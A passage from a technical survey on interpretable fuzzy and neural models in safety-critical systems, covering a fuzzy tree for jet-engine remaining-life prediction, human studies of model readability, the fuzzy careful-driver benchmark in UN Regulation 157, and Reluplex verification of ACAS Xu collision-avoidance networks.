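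The component level translates health values into damage by comparing them with the degrading engines in the training data. A value at or below the 10th percentile counts as failed (damage 1), one at the median as degrading (0.5), and one at or above the 90th percentile as healthy (0). Suppose the 10th percentile for compressor efficiency is −0.020 and the median is −0.010. An estimate of −0.015 is then failed to degree 0.5 and degrading to degree 0.5, so the damage is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If flow capacity gives 0.30, the compressor's damage is the larger of the two, 0.75. This number shows where the compressor stands among the reference engines, not how much of its life has gone. Henry and colleagues have not tested whether the thresholds suit any other fleet.

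The genetic algorithm adjusts only 63 numbers, all in the top two levels: 42 rule conclusions and 21 settings for the membership functions. Its adjustments must never let more damage increase the remaining life, and they must keep the remaining life at 0 if any component's damage reaches 1. The second restriction prevents the problem with the drone's "stop" rule, which failed because the formula averaged it with rules to keep flying. Once a component's damage reaches 1, every rule that can still fire has the same conclusion, so averaging can't change it.

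Because of this restriction, the model predicts that an engine has no flights left as soon as one health estimate is as bad as the worst tenth of the reference values, even if the engine has several flights remaining.

### Accuracy with 333 fitted numbers

Henry and colleagues measure accuracy by the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight. On test engines not used in training, the error was 8.44 flights for the ten engines with faults in several components and 11.51 flights for all 39. They also report that the model accounts for 73.5% of the variation in remaining life across the 39 engines. This implies that predicting the average remaining life for every flight would give an error of about 22 flights, roughly twice the model's.

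This result is more convincing because the model does not receive the engine's age, which would have been an easy clue in a fleet where every engine flies until it fails. Two other choices make the result look better than it would in service. Henry and colleagues cap the remaining life at its median value at the onset of degradation, which removes the longest predictions. They also correct the sensors using the first fifth of each engine's life, a period whose length is unknown until the engine fails. They disclose both choices but do not recalculate the errors with a fixed number of early flights.

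They list published results for other models on the same benchmark:

| Model | Fitted numbers | Error (flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 4,089,465 | 6.24 |
| Convolutional network | 1,030,000 | 12.5 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 169,401 | 7.31 |
| Small neural network | 10,631 | 8.20 |
| Fuzzy tree, all faults | 333 | 11.51 |
| Fuzzy tree, several faults at once | 333 | 8.44 |

Henry and colleagues draw no ranking from these figures, because the studies used different engines, test splits, inputs and caps, and nobody reran the older models under the new conditions. The closest match in test data is between the small network, with an error of 8.20, and the tree's result for all faults, where the tree's error is 40% higher despite a cap that favours it. The tree's error of 8.44 is nearer to the network's, but the test data are less closely matched. The tree is much smaller than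 the network. It is unknown whether a neural network would still be more accurate in a fair test, and by how much.

### The price of fixed meaning

A better-controlled comparison used two versions of the tree. One kept the fixed damage formula at the component level, while the other adjusted that level during training to predict remaining life. Everything else was the same, including the engines in each split. On engines with several faults, the average error was 8.07 flights with the fixed formula and 6.78 with the adjustable version.

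That is a difference of about 1.3 flights, the figure Henry and colleagues give in their conclusion. They also compared the two versions engine by engine, which removes the variation between easy and hard test groups. Across 11 engines, the fixed version was worse by 2.14 flights on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 3.34. The whole interval is above zero, so the fixed version was clearly less accurate, and the 1.3 flights given in the conclusion is near the low end of the interval.

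The full loss of accuracy from fixing the rules' meaning may be greater than 2.14, because both versions kept the frozen health rules and the experiment measured only the effect of fixing the damage formula. A tree in which the search could change everything might be more accurate still, but its intermediate values would probably mean even less.

For an airline, the trade could easily be worthwhile. An additional error of two flights matters little if a reliable component reading saves workers from dismantling the wrong module. But the study measured the added error and not any maintenance decisions, so the benefit is still hypothetical.

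Freezing the health rules ensures that the search for remaining life cannot change what they compute, but the rules may have been wrong from the start. Henry and colleagues call this guarantee non-interference and distinguish it from physical correctness. Fitting the health rules also required the true efficiency and flow capacity of each component. The simulator supplies these, but a real engine has fewer independent measurements than the ten values needed.

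### Training for accuracy and readability in turn

Other researchers let training move the fuzzy sets but try to keep them readable. This is difficult with ANFIS, which tunes fuzzy rules like a neural network. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin (2025) gives ANFIS's difficulty in preserving the meaning of words as one reason to build rules another way. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026) warns that automatic tuning can make words lose their meaning, particularly when the data are skewed.

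Khaled and colleagues propose a version of ANFIS that alternates between two goals. In each round, it calculates the best rule conclusions, shifts the fuzzy sets to reduce the prediction error, and then moves the centres of neighbouring sets until they are a target distance apart. The distance between two sets with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths s₁ and s₂ is

D = √[(c₁ − c₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²].

They tested it on nine public datasets, with five rules each and a target distance between neighbouring sets of up to 0.5. Ordinary ANFIS left the sets only 0.08 to 0.16 apart, while the new method reached 0.50 every time. The share of variation that the model explained fell by 0.02 or less on seven datasets, rose by 0.03 on another, and fell from 0.56 to 0.43 on the last, which concerns noise from aircraft wings. The more common approach of adding both goals into one score did much worse. On data from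 a power plant, it could not get the sets even 0.25 apart without the explained share dropping below 0.8, compared with 0.92 for the new method.

These results suggest that rules can be made readable without much sacrifice, but the distance formula is a weak measure of readability. By this formula, two sets centred on the same point, with widths of 0.05 and 0.55, are 0.5 apart. One means "about half" and the other covers nearly everything, so they could hardly be labelled "low" and "medium". The experiments rely on this weakness to some extent. The method keeps all centres between 0 and 1, so among five sets at least two neighbours have centres no more than 0.25 apart. Those two can reach a distance of 0.5 only if their widths differ by at least 0.43.

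Khaled and colleagues also report that the method has difficulty with 50 rules, because so many sets cannot all be distinct within the same range and still cover it sensibly. Even well-separated sets may not match anything physical. For example, the method could keep "low damage" and "high damage" far apart on a scale that no longer measures damage.

### Faults that the sensors do not reveal

To find out which names the sensors could support, Henry and colleagues tried all 286 possible groups of three sensors for each of the ten health values. They scored every group on engines outside the training set. The first score was the rank correlation between the estimated and true values, which had to be at least 0.50. The second was specificity, which measures whether an estimate stays quiet when the fault is on the other shaft:

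specificity = 1 − (average size of the estimate when only the other shaft is degrading) / (average size when the component itself is degrading).

If an estimate averages 0.002 in the first case and 0.008 in the second, its specificity is 0.75. The minimum was 0.40.

| Component | Specificity, efficiency | Specificity, flow capacity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure compressor | 0.74 | 0.66 | Both diagnosable |
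| Low-pressure turbine | 0.54 | 0.42 | Efficiency diagnosable, flow marginal |
| High-pressure turbine | 0.50 | 0.60 | Both marginal |
| Low-pressure compressor | 0.11–0.32 for both | | No group of sensors passes |
| Fan | 0.15–0.40 for both | | No group of sensors passes |

"Marginal" means the value exceeded the minimum by no more than it varied between test splits. The accepted figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of 286 and comes from the same fleet that Henry and colleagues used for the selection.

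The estimate of the low-pressure turbine's flow capacity shows why the second score, specificity, is necessary. Its correlation with its target was 0.90, the highest of all, so it would have seemed the best diagnosis in the tree on correlation alone. But it barely passed on specificity, because it also responds to problems on the other shaft.

The specificity score is also incomplete, because it compares only components on different shafts. Henry and colleagues did not test whether the high-pressure compressor's rules also respond to a fault in the high-pressure turbine. So "high-pressure compressor damage", the best-supported name in the tree, might sometimes indicate a fault in the turbine on the same shaft, which would send a mechanic to the wrong module.

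The search predicted where the estimate of remaining life would fail. When Henry and colleagues held out each group of faults in turn for testing, most errors were between 10 and 13 flights. For engines with only a fan fault, the error was 19.59, hardly better than the 24 or so from always predicting the average. The damage value stopped rising partway, so the model kept predicting many remaining flights as these engines approached failure. The rule that a failed component leaves no remaining life did not help, because no component's estimated damage reached 1.

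A possible reason is that the engine's controller adds fuel to hold the fan at its set speed, which hides the wear in measurements that other faults also affect. Henry and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Readings from take-off, when the engine works harder, might reveal more.

They argue that the tree at least fails visibly, because its damage value levels off, whereas an ordinary network would return the same wrong number with no sign of a problem. This helps an engineer who already knows that the fan is the problem. To anyone else, the plateau looks as if the engine has stopped getting worse. The study does not test a warning based on the plateau, which would need a way to distinguish a failure of the tree from an engine whose condition has stabilized.

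### Four properties that a solver could check

Henry and colleagues list four properties that a solver could prove about the tree, as engineers did for the StarCraft squad. The first is that damage always stays between 0 and 1 and remaining life between 0 and the cap. The second is that remaining life is 0 if a component's estimated damage is 1. The third is that higher damage to a component never reduces the damage to its shaft or increases the remaining life. The fourth is that the rules cover every permitted input. They did not run a solver, and they state that none of the four has been proved yet.

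The third property is the most useful because it rules out the kind of fault found in the collision-avoidance controller, whose turns became weaker as the aircraft got closer. It holds because the membership functions shift weight from rules for lower damage to rules for higher damage as a component's damage rises. The restriction on the genetic algorithm ensures that the higher-damage rules never allow more flights than the lower-damage rules, so the weighted average cannot rise. A solver would mainly confirm that the software matches this description.

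All four properties would hold for the engines with fan faults, even though the tree estimated their damage incorrectly, because the properties concern the estimated damage rather than the actual damage.

### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

If the rules can be wrong in this way, someone has to notice the errors. Supporters of readable models often assume that people notice more errors when they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a simple sum with either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either the formula or only its result. Every group saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so any difference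 between groups came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Seeing it did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

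The exception was the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, telling participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, but caution that they tested only laypeople and one simple type of model. They designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, so reading it did help them find its weaknesses in advance, even though it did not help participants price an apartment.

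A small study with fuzzy rules suggests the same. In *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, Fernández, Gámez and colleagues asked 26 researchers in fuzzy systems to judge whether a fuzzy decision tree had correctly identified beers from their colour, bitterness and strength. The participants saw the tree, how strongly each branch applied and an explanation in words. For half of them, the explanation also mentioned anything unusual, for example that a stout is rarely so weak.

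Each participant saw two wrong answers. In both groups, 8 of 13 people accepted each of them as correct. With the ordinary explanation, one person in 13 recognised the error. With the added remark, two did so in one task and three in the other. Fernández and colleagues conclude that the remarks help, but a difference of one or two people could easily be chance, and they report no significance test. More strikingly, most specialists in this type of model accepted its mistakes even though they could see all its workings. However, they were not specialists in beer, and an engine mechanic would know more about engines than they did about beer.

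Newer experiments use other kinds of readable models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who predicted demand for rental bicycles had an average error of 108.75 with a readable model and 115.90 with a black box, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues deliberately trained a readable model on too little data, so that it made mistakes such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Their 42 participants predicted better than the model, with an average error of 99 against 121, but identified only about a third of its weak regions. Guessing would have identified a sixth. Because everyone saw the model's workings, the study can't show whether seeing them helped or whether participants relied on what they already knew about cycling in high winds.

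Explanations in words do not seem to solve the problem either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overruled wrong advice from an AI system 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, but the difference was not significant.

The form of a model also affects how well people can predict its decisions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people make such predictions using either if-then rules or a list of weights. Weights helped more for rating wine, where each property has a steady effect, and rules helped more for mushrooms, where the properties interact. People did worse when they had to remember the rules than when they could see them. These rules formed a single small tree over six properties and were far fewer than the engine model's 411 rules.

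None of these experiments used a fuzzy system to support a safety decision. Henry and colleagues' tree would suit such a test because it is already known that it cannot diagnose fans. Researchers could give maintenance engineers the records of engines with failing fans. One group would see only the predicted number of remaining flights, and a second would also see the damage values. A third could see a plain warning that the model cannot diagnose fans. The researchers would then count how many engineers in each group ask for an inspection.

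## A fuzzy model of a careful driver in UN vehicle regulation

A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses a fuzzy model as a standard for another system, rather than to choose an action or estimate a quantity, as the fuzzy rules described so far do. The model simulates a careful human driver, and an automated car has to avoid the crashes that this simulated driver avoids. The model consists of a few published formulas, even though the car's own software may contain neural networks that nobody can follow step by step.

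*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering, speed and brakes on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original 2021 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must carry out a fallback manoeuvre that minimises the risk, such as stopping the car.

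Under the regulation, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex sets out how to tell which collisions are preventable in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Engineers simulate a competent and careful driver in each situation at many speeds and distances. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the automated system must avoid it too. Otherwise the crash counts as unpreventable, although under the annex, automated systems should still avoid some of these crashes.

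The standard therefore permits crashes that real people avoid if the simulated driver reacts too slowly, and requires more than real people can do if it reacts too early. The annex offers two driver models as guidance, one based on fixed thresholds and one on fuzzy logic, but has no rule for cases where they disagree.

### Braking in proportion to the risk

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, developed the Fuzzy Safety Model. For a cut-in, the model starts with a lateral check, which compares the time the other car will take to close the sideways gap with the time the automated car will take to pass it completely, plus 0.1 seconds. The model goes on to a longitudinal check if the first time is shorter and the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the automated car.

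Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A car 90.7 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 20 metres per second and drifting sideways towards it at 0.5 metres per second. The sideways gap between them is 1.5 metres, and each car is 5 metres long. The other car will close the gap in 1.5/0.5 = 3 seconds. The automated car needs (90.7 + 5 + 5)/10 + 0.1 = 10.2 seconds to get past, so the lateral check finds a risk.

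The longitudinal check calculates two measures between 0 and 1. Each is in effect a membership function for a gap that is too short. The proactive measure allows for the possibility that the other car makes an emergency stop, braking at 7 m/s². If v is the automated car's speed and u is the other car's, the two distances that define it are

safe distance = 0.75v + v²/8 − u²/14 + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/12 − u²/14.

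The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds. The 8 and the 12 are twice the braking rates, which are 4 m/s² for comfortable braking and 6 m/s² for hard braking. In the example, the safe distance is 108.4 metres and the unsafe distance is 68.9 metres. The model subtracts a margin of 2 metres from the actual gap, which leaves 88.7 metres. This is halfway between the two distances, so the proactive value is 0.5.

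The critical measure assumes that the other car keeps its speed. If the automated car has not started to slow down, the gap it needs depends only on the closing speed, which here is 10 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres during the reaction time. Matching the other car's speed then takes another 12.5 metres with comfortable braking or 8.3 with hard braking. The critical value is therefore 0 at gaps of 20 metres or more and 1 below 15.8 metres.

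If the critical value is 0, the model brakes at the proactive value times 4 m/s², which here is 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s². If the critical value is above 0, it brakes at 4 m/s² plus the critical value times 2 m/s². The table shows the braking at other gaps, with both speeds unchanged.

| Gap | Proactive value | Critical value | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90.7 m | 0.5 | 0 | 2 m/s² |
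| 50 m | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 17.9 m | 1 | 0.5 | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1 | 1 | 6 m/s² |

Each formula is a weighted average of two rules, as in the drone's speed calculation. The proactive formula averages "no braking" and "brake at 4", and the critical one averages "brake at 4" and "brake at 6". The model doesn't average the two formulas with each other. When the critical value is above 0, the model uses only the critical formula, so the proactive one can't weaken an emergency response.

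This order of precedence also makes it easy to prove by hand that, at fixed speeds, a shorter gap never leads to weaker braking. Both measures can only rise as the gap shrinks, and the proactive formula never gives more than 4 m/s², while the critical formula never gives less. The collision-avoidance controller for drones lacked this property, since its turns became weaker as the aircraft got closer. The proof works only for gaps above 2 metres, because the published formula, read literally, assigns no proactive value below that. The software presumably does assign one.

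Braking can be more abrupt than in the table. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. The critical value rises above 0 at 135 metres, when the proactive value is only 0.1. The requested braking then jumps from 0.4 to 4 m/s², although the simulated braking takes about 0.3 seconds to build up.

### Models that wait for danger

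The regulation's other driver model, which researchers call the competent and careful driver model, uses fixed thresholds. The simulated driver notices a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes hard, at about 7.6 m/s², only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away.

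In the example, this driver doesn't react until the gap has shrunk to 20 metres. Braking hard then still avoids the crash, with about 10 metres to spare. The fixed delay of 1.15 seconds between noticing the other car and braking matters more when that car swerves quickly. During the delay, a car moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second covers about 0.6 metres. At 1.5 metres per second it covers 1.7 metres, which could put it well inside the lane.

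Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a more sophisticated model proposed by industry, sets minimum safe distances ahead and to the side. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), the car starts to brake once it has violated both distances. The model guarantees the safety of a vehicle that obeys its constraints only if specific assumptions hold.

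In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) object that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the regulation's earlier models allow only two responses, no reaction or full braking. Good drivers often slow down gently before a situation becomes an emergency. Their objection has support in the regulation, which separately requires automated systems to show "anticipatory behaviour", for example towards cars that cut in.

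### Tests on ordinary traffic

Mattas and colleagues, who developed the fuzzy model, compared it with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and two models from the regulation at the time. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations in which a crash was unavoidable. They also checked how well each model classified situations from real traffic, and concluded that the fuzzy model was the most suitable of the four. Because of these results, the fuzzy model was included in the proposal to amend the regulation.

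The recordings came from drones filming German motorways. Because they show everyday driving without crashes, they can show that the fuzzy model is too lenient a benchmark, but not that it is too strict. A benchmark is too lenient if its simulated driver crashes in a situation that an ordinary driver handled. If it is too strict, with a simulated driver who brakes at the slightest movement, that driver will still avoid every crash.

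De Gelder and Op den Camp used the same recordings to examine how the regulation describes situations. It reduces a cut-in to a few numbers and assumes, for instance, that the other car moves sideways at a constant speed. They selected 362 real cut-ins, varied the initial gap in ten steps and ran four driver models on both the recorded movements and simplified versions. The simplification changed the results significantly, and the size of the change depended on the situation, the driver model and the test for failure. Some alternative simplifications came closer to the recorded movements. Two laboratories using the same published driver model could therefore disagree about whether a crash was preventable.

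### Thirty-eight near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the regulation's two models on more dangerous cut-ins. The data came from a US project in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. The study used 38 near-crashes from a set of 685 critical cut-ins, after excluding cases such as those with poor video, a distracted driver or a driver who steered away instead of braking.

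For each near-crash, they reconstructed both cars' movements from the video. They then removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model operate the brakes. With no braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Median timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
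| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In all three crashes of the threshold model, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. Three crashes in 24 dangerous cases give only a rough estimate of how often the model fails. But this benchmark would count each of the three as unpreventable, even though a person had prevented it. The only doubt is whether the researchers reconstructed the movements accurately, since some of the video was poor, especially at night.

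The evidence against the fuzzy model is weaker. Olleja and colleagues think the drivers in their sample were average or somewhat less safe than average. Two-thirds were under 35, and the project mostly identified near-crashes by sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking, so it would have missed drivers who slowed down in good time. A careful driver ought to brake earlier than those in the sample did. The human drivers braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane in 63% of cases, which is much closer to the fuzzy model's 71% than to the threshold model's 35%.

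The movements that made the fuzzy model brake count against it. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues add that, in the developers' own study, the model braked in many everyday situations where the other car never crossed the lane marking.

This follows from the formulas. In the worked example, the automated car needs 10.2 seconds to get past, so any car that would close the sideways gap within that time fails the lateral check. If the gap is 1.5 metres, a drift of 0.15 metres per second is enough to fail, and that may be just ordinary wandering within a lane. Although the model is called fuzzy, the lateral check is pass or fail, and only the longitudinal measures are graded. A car drifting at 0.15 metres per second therefore causes the same braking as one swerving at 1.5 metres per second.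 Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other car reaches the automated car's path.

They conclude that the threshold model seems "neither competent nor careful", that the fuzzy model "may be overly careful", and that both need substantial improvement if they are to be part of a regulation. In their example, a car drifts slightly, stays in its lane for a second or two and then swerves across. The fuzzy model may already have slowed because of the drift, and so avoid a crash that a careful person would not. The regulation would then hold the automated car to a stricter standard than a human driver could meet.

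If the benchmark is too lenient, the regulation can approve a car that crashes where people do not. If it is too strict, an automated car has to do better than a person, but the standard is still physically achievable, because the simulated driver met it with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking of no more than 6 m/s². A manufacturer might meet the strict standard by making the car brake for every drift, which would annoy passengers and could endanger the traffic behind. Even so, the fuzzy model seems the better of the two for deciding which crashes to excuse.

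In later work from the Joint Research Centre, Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) staged cut-ins on a test track to find out whether the model can also grade preventable situations by difficulty. They report that it can, and that the grades help in choosing a small number of varied tests. This is useful to a laboratory that can run only a few track tests, but the study didn't test the model against human drivers, so it doesn't settle whether the model brakes when a careful person would.

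Both of the regulation's models can only brake, while a real driver might change lanes. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added an evasive lane change, which made the benchmark more demanding, especially when the speeds differed greatly. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 metres to remove a speed difference of 10 metres per second, but 75 metres to remove one of 30, so at high speed steering round the obstacle is often the only way to avoid a collision.

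### What publication made possible

Olleja and colleagues could find these faults because the regulation gives the formulas and parameters, and both models have open-source versions. A reader can also use the formulas to trace the fuzzy model's early braking to a single line of the lateral check. Outside researchers cannot examine the MiniMed 780G in this way because the published accounts do not list its rules.

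Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation states the threshold model's values without giving sources or reasons for them, although the Japanese car industry has published some background. For example, the regulation does not explain why the simulated driver waits until a collision is less than 2 seconds away rather than 3.

The benchmark is also a limited safeguard. It doesn't run in the car and cannot stop a bad decision on the road. It classifies simulated situations one at a time, so a pass covers only the situations in which the learned driving system was tested.

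### The newer UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

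The new regulation keeps the competent and careful driver as a standard but does not tie it to a particular model. Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and its safety case, which argues with evidence that the system is safe enough.

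A draft guidance document treats the careful driver as a general concept for comparison, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the concept. They may compare their system with a simulated driver, use an approach based on behaviour or combine several methods, and no method is presumed better. A manufacturer could therefore still choose the Fuzzy Safety Model or use its own driver model. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

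Consumer advocates and carmakers both criticised this vagueness when the US government asked for comments on parallel global rules that use the same standard. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also wanted independent experts to assess each safety case, so that the decision would not rest solely with the manufacturer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wrote that the standard defines no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. It also objected to a draft provision that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", arguing that some collisions are unavoidable. Regulation 157 needed driver models for this reason, to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

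The Alliance adds that researchers are still working out how to measure a careful driver, and the near-crash study supports this. Writing either of the existing models into the new rules would have extended its faults to many more kinds of driving. But if each manufacturer keeps its own driver model private, only the approval authority can check whether the simulated driver is careful, and outside researchers cannot repeat what Olleja and colleagues did. If manufacturers had to publish the driver model they use, with its parameters, they could still choose their own and others could test it.

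## Aircraft collision avoidance: a neural network with a table as fallback

The Fuzzy Safety Model serves as a reference only during a car's approval, but an aircraft can carry its reference in flight. In one design for unmanned aircraft, small neural networks advise how to avoid collisions, and part of a much larger table takes over wherever engineers have found that the networks may deviate from the table.

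The table comes from ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS, which large airliners carry. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives one of five advisories every second: a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. Studies of ACAS X usually count a collision when the other aircraft, known as the intruder, comes within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

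### A table of 600 million scores

Engineers computed the advice long before any flight. They used a Markov decision process, a model that gives, for each situation and each advisory, the probability of every situation that may follow. Collisions have a high cost in this model and alerts a low one. For every situation s and advisory a, a computer then finds the expected total cost

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′),

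where the sum runs over the situations s′ that may come next and the minimum is over the next advisory a′. The best advisory is the one with the lowest Q.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a turn advisory a penalty of 5. If flying straight on leads to a collision with probability 0.001, its expected penalty is 10. A turn that cuts the probability to 0.0001 has an expected penalty of 5 + 1 = 6, so the system advises it. If the probability is only 0.0004, flying on has an expected penalty of 4, which is less than the 5 for any turn advisory, and the system gives no alert. This is compensation, as in the weighted sum for job assignment. The calculation accepts a little more risk in return for fewer alerts, and the penalties people chose determine how much.

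Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, puts the resulting grid at 120 million situations. Each situation has a score for each of five advisories, which makes 600 million scores. The engineers had already thinned the table by a factor of 180, removing points where neighbouring scores differed little, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers often have less memory than that.

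Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. Its roughly 600,000 parameters take up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Training with plain squared error worked poorly because the two best scores are often close, so a small error can reverse their order. They therefore added a penalty when the network scored the best advisory as worse than it was, or another advisory as better. With the penalty, the network kept 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72% to 74% without it. Over the whole grid, its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of situations.

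They then simulated 1.5 million encounters with noisy sensors, weighting each by how likely it was.

| | Table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100,000 encounters | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Encounters in which the advice changed direction | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The network did better than the table it copies. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the table's use of the nearest grid point, which makes its advice change in jumps, while the network's scores vary smoothly between points. In one simulated encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the aircraft passed in front of the intruder. The aircraft that followed the table turned too late and collided. Most of the simulated encounters were near misses, however, and the researchers caution that the network may not give fewer alerts in ordinary traffic.

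The network was also about 100 times slower than looking up a table entry. Researchers later divided the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,300 parameters. Together they still need less than 3 megabytes, and each decision requires running only one.

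The networks save memory, but an inspector can no longer rely on looking up table entries to check the advice and needs another method.

### How a solver handles the networks

Each unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether it violates a property.

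*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a network of two units. For an input x, the first unit outputs h₁ = max(0, x), the second outputs h₂ = max(0, −x), and the network returns y = h₁ + h₂. To prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, a solver looks for an input that makes y greater than 1, which it can do by going through the four possible cases.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
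|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x from 0 to 1 | y = x, at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x from −1 to 0 | y = −x, at most 1 |
| Active | Active | None | None |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 | y = 0 |

No case contains a violation, so the property holds. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

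Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases by postponing them. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and lets them be temporarily inconsistent. Suppose the question is whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 0.5. Because y = h₁ + h₂, it also raises h₁ to 0.5. The first unit's input is still 0, which is now inconsistent with its output, so the solver raises that input, which is x, to 0.5. This makes the second unit's input −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. All the values are now consistent, so the solver has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting the problem into cases.

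Reluplex splits a unit into active and inactive cases only after trying several times to repair it. It also narrows the range of each variable during the search. If x must lie between 0.2 and 1, for example, the first unit has to be active and the second inactive, so neither needs splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. Z3, the solver that checked the fuzzy turn rules for drones, has no such shortcuts for ReLUs. It solved none of eight simple test problems within four hours, while Reluplex solved each in 93 seconds or less.

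### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
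| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
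| Three more tests of consistent advice within a region | 1 each | Proved for all | 83 |

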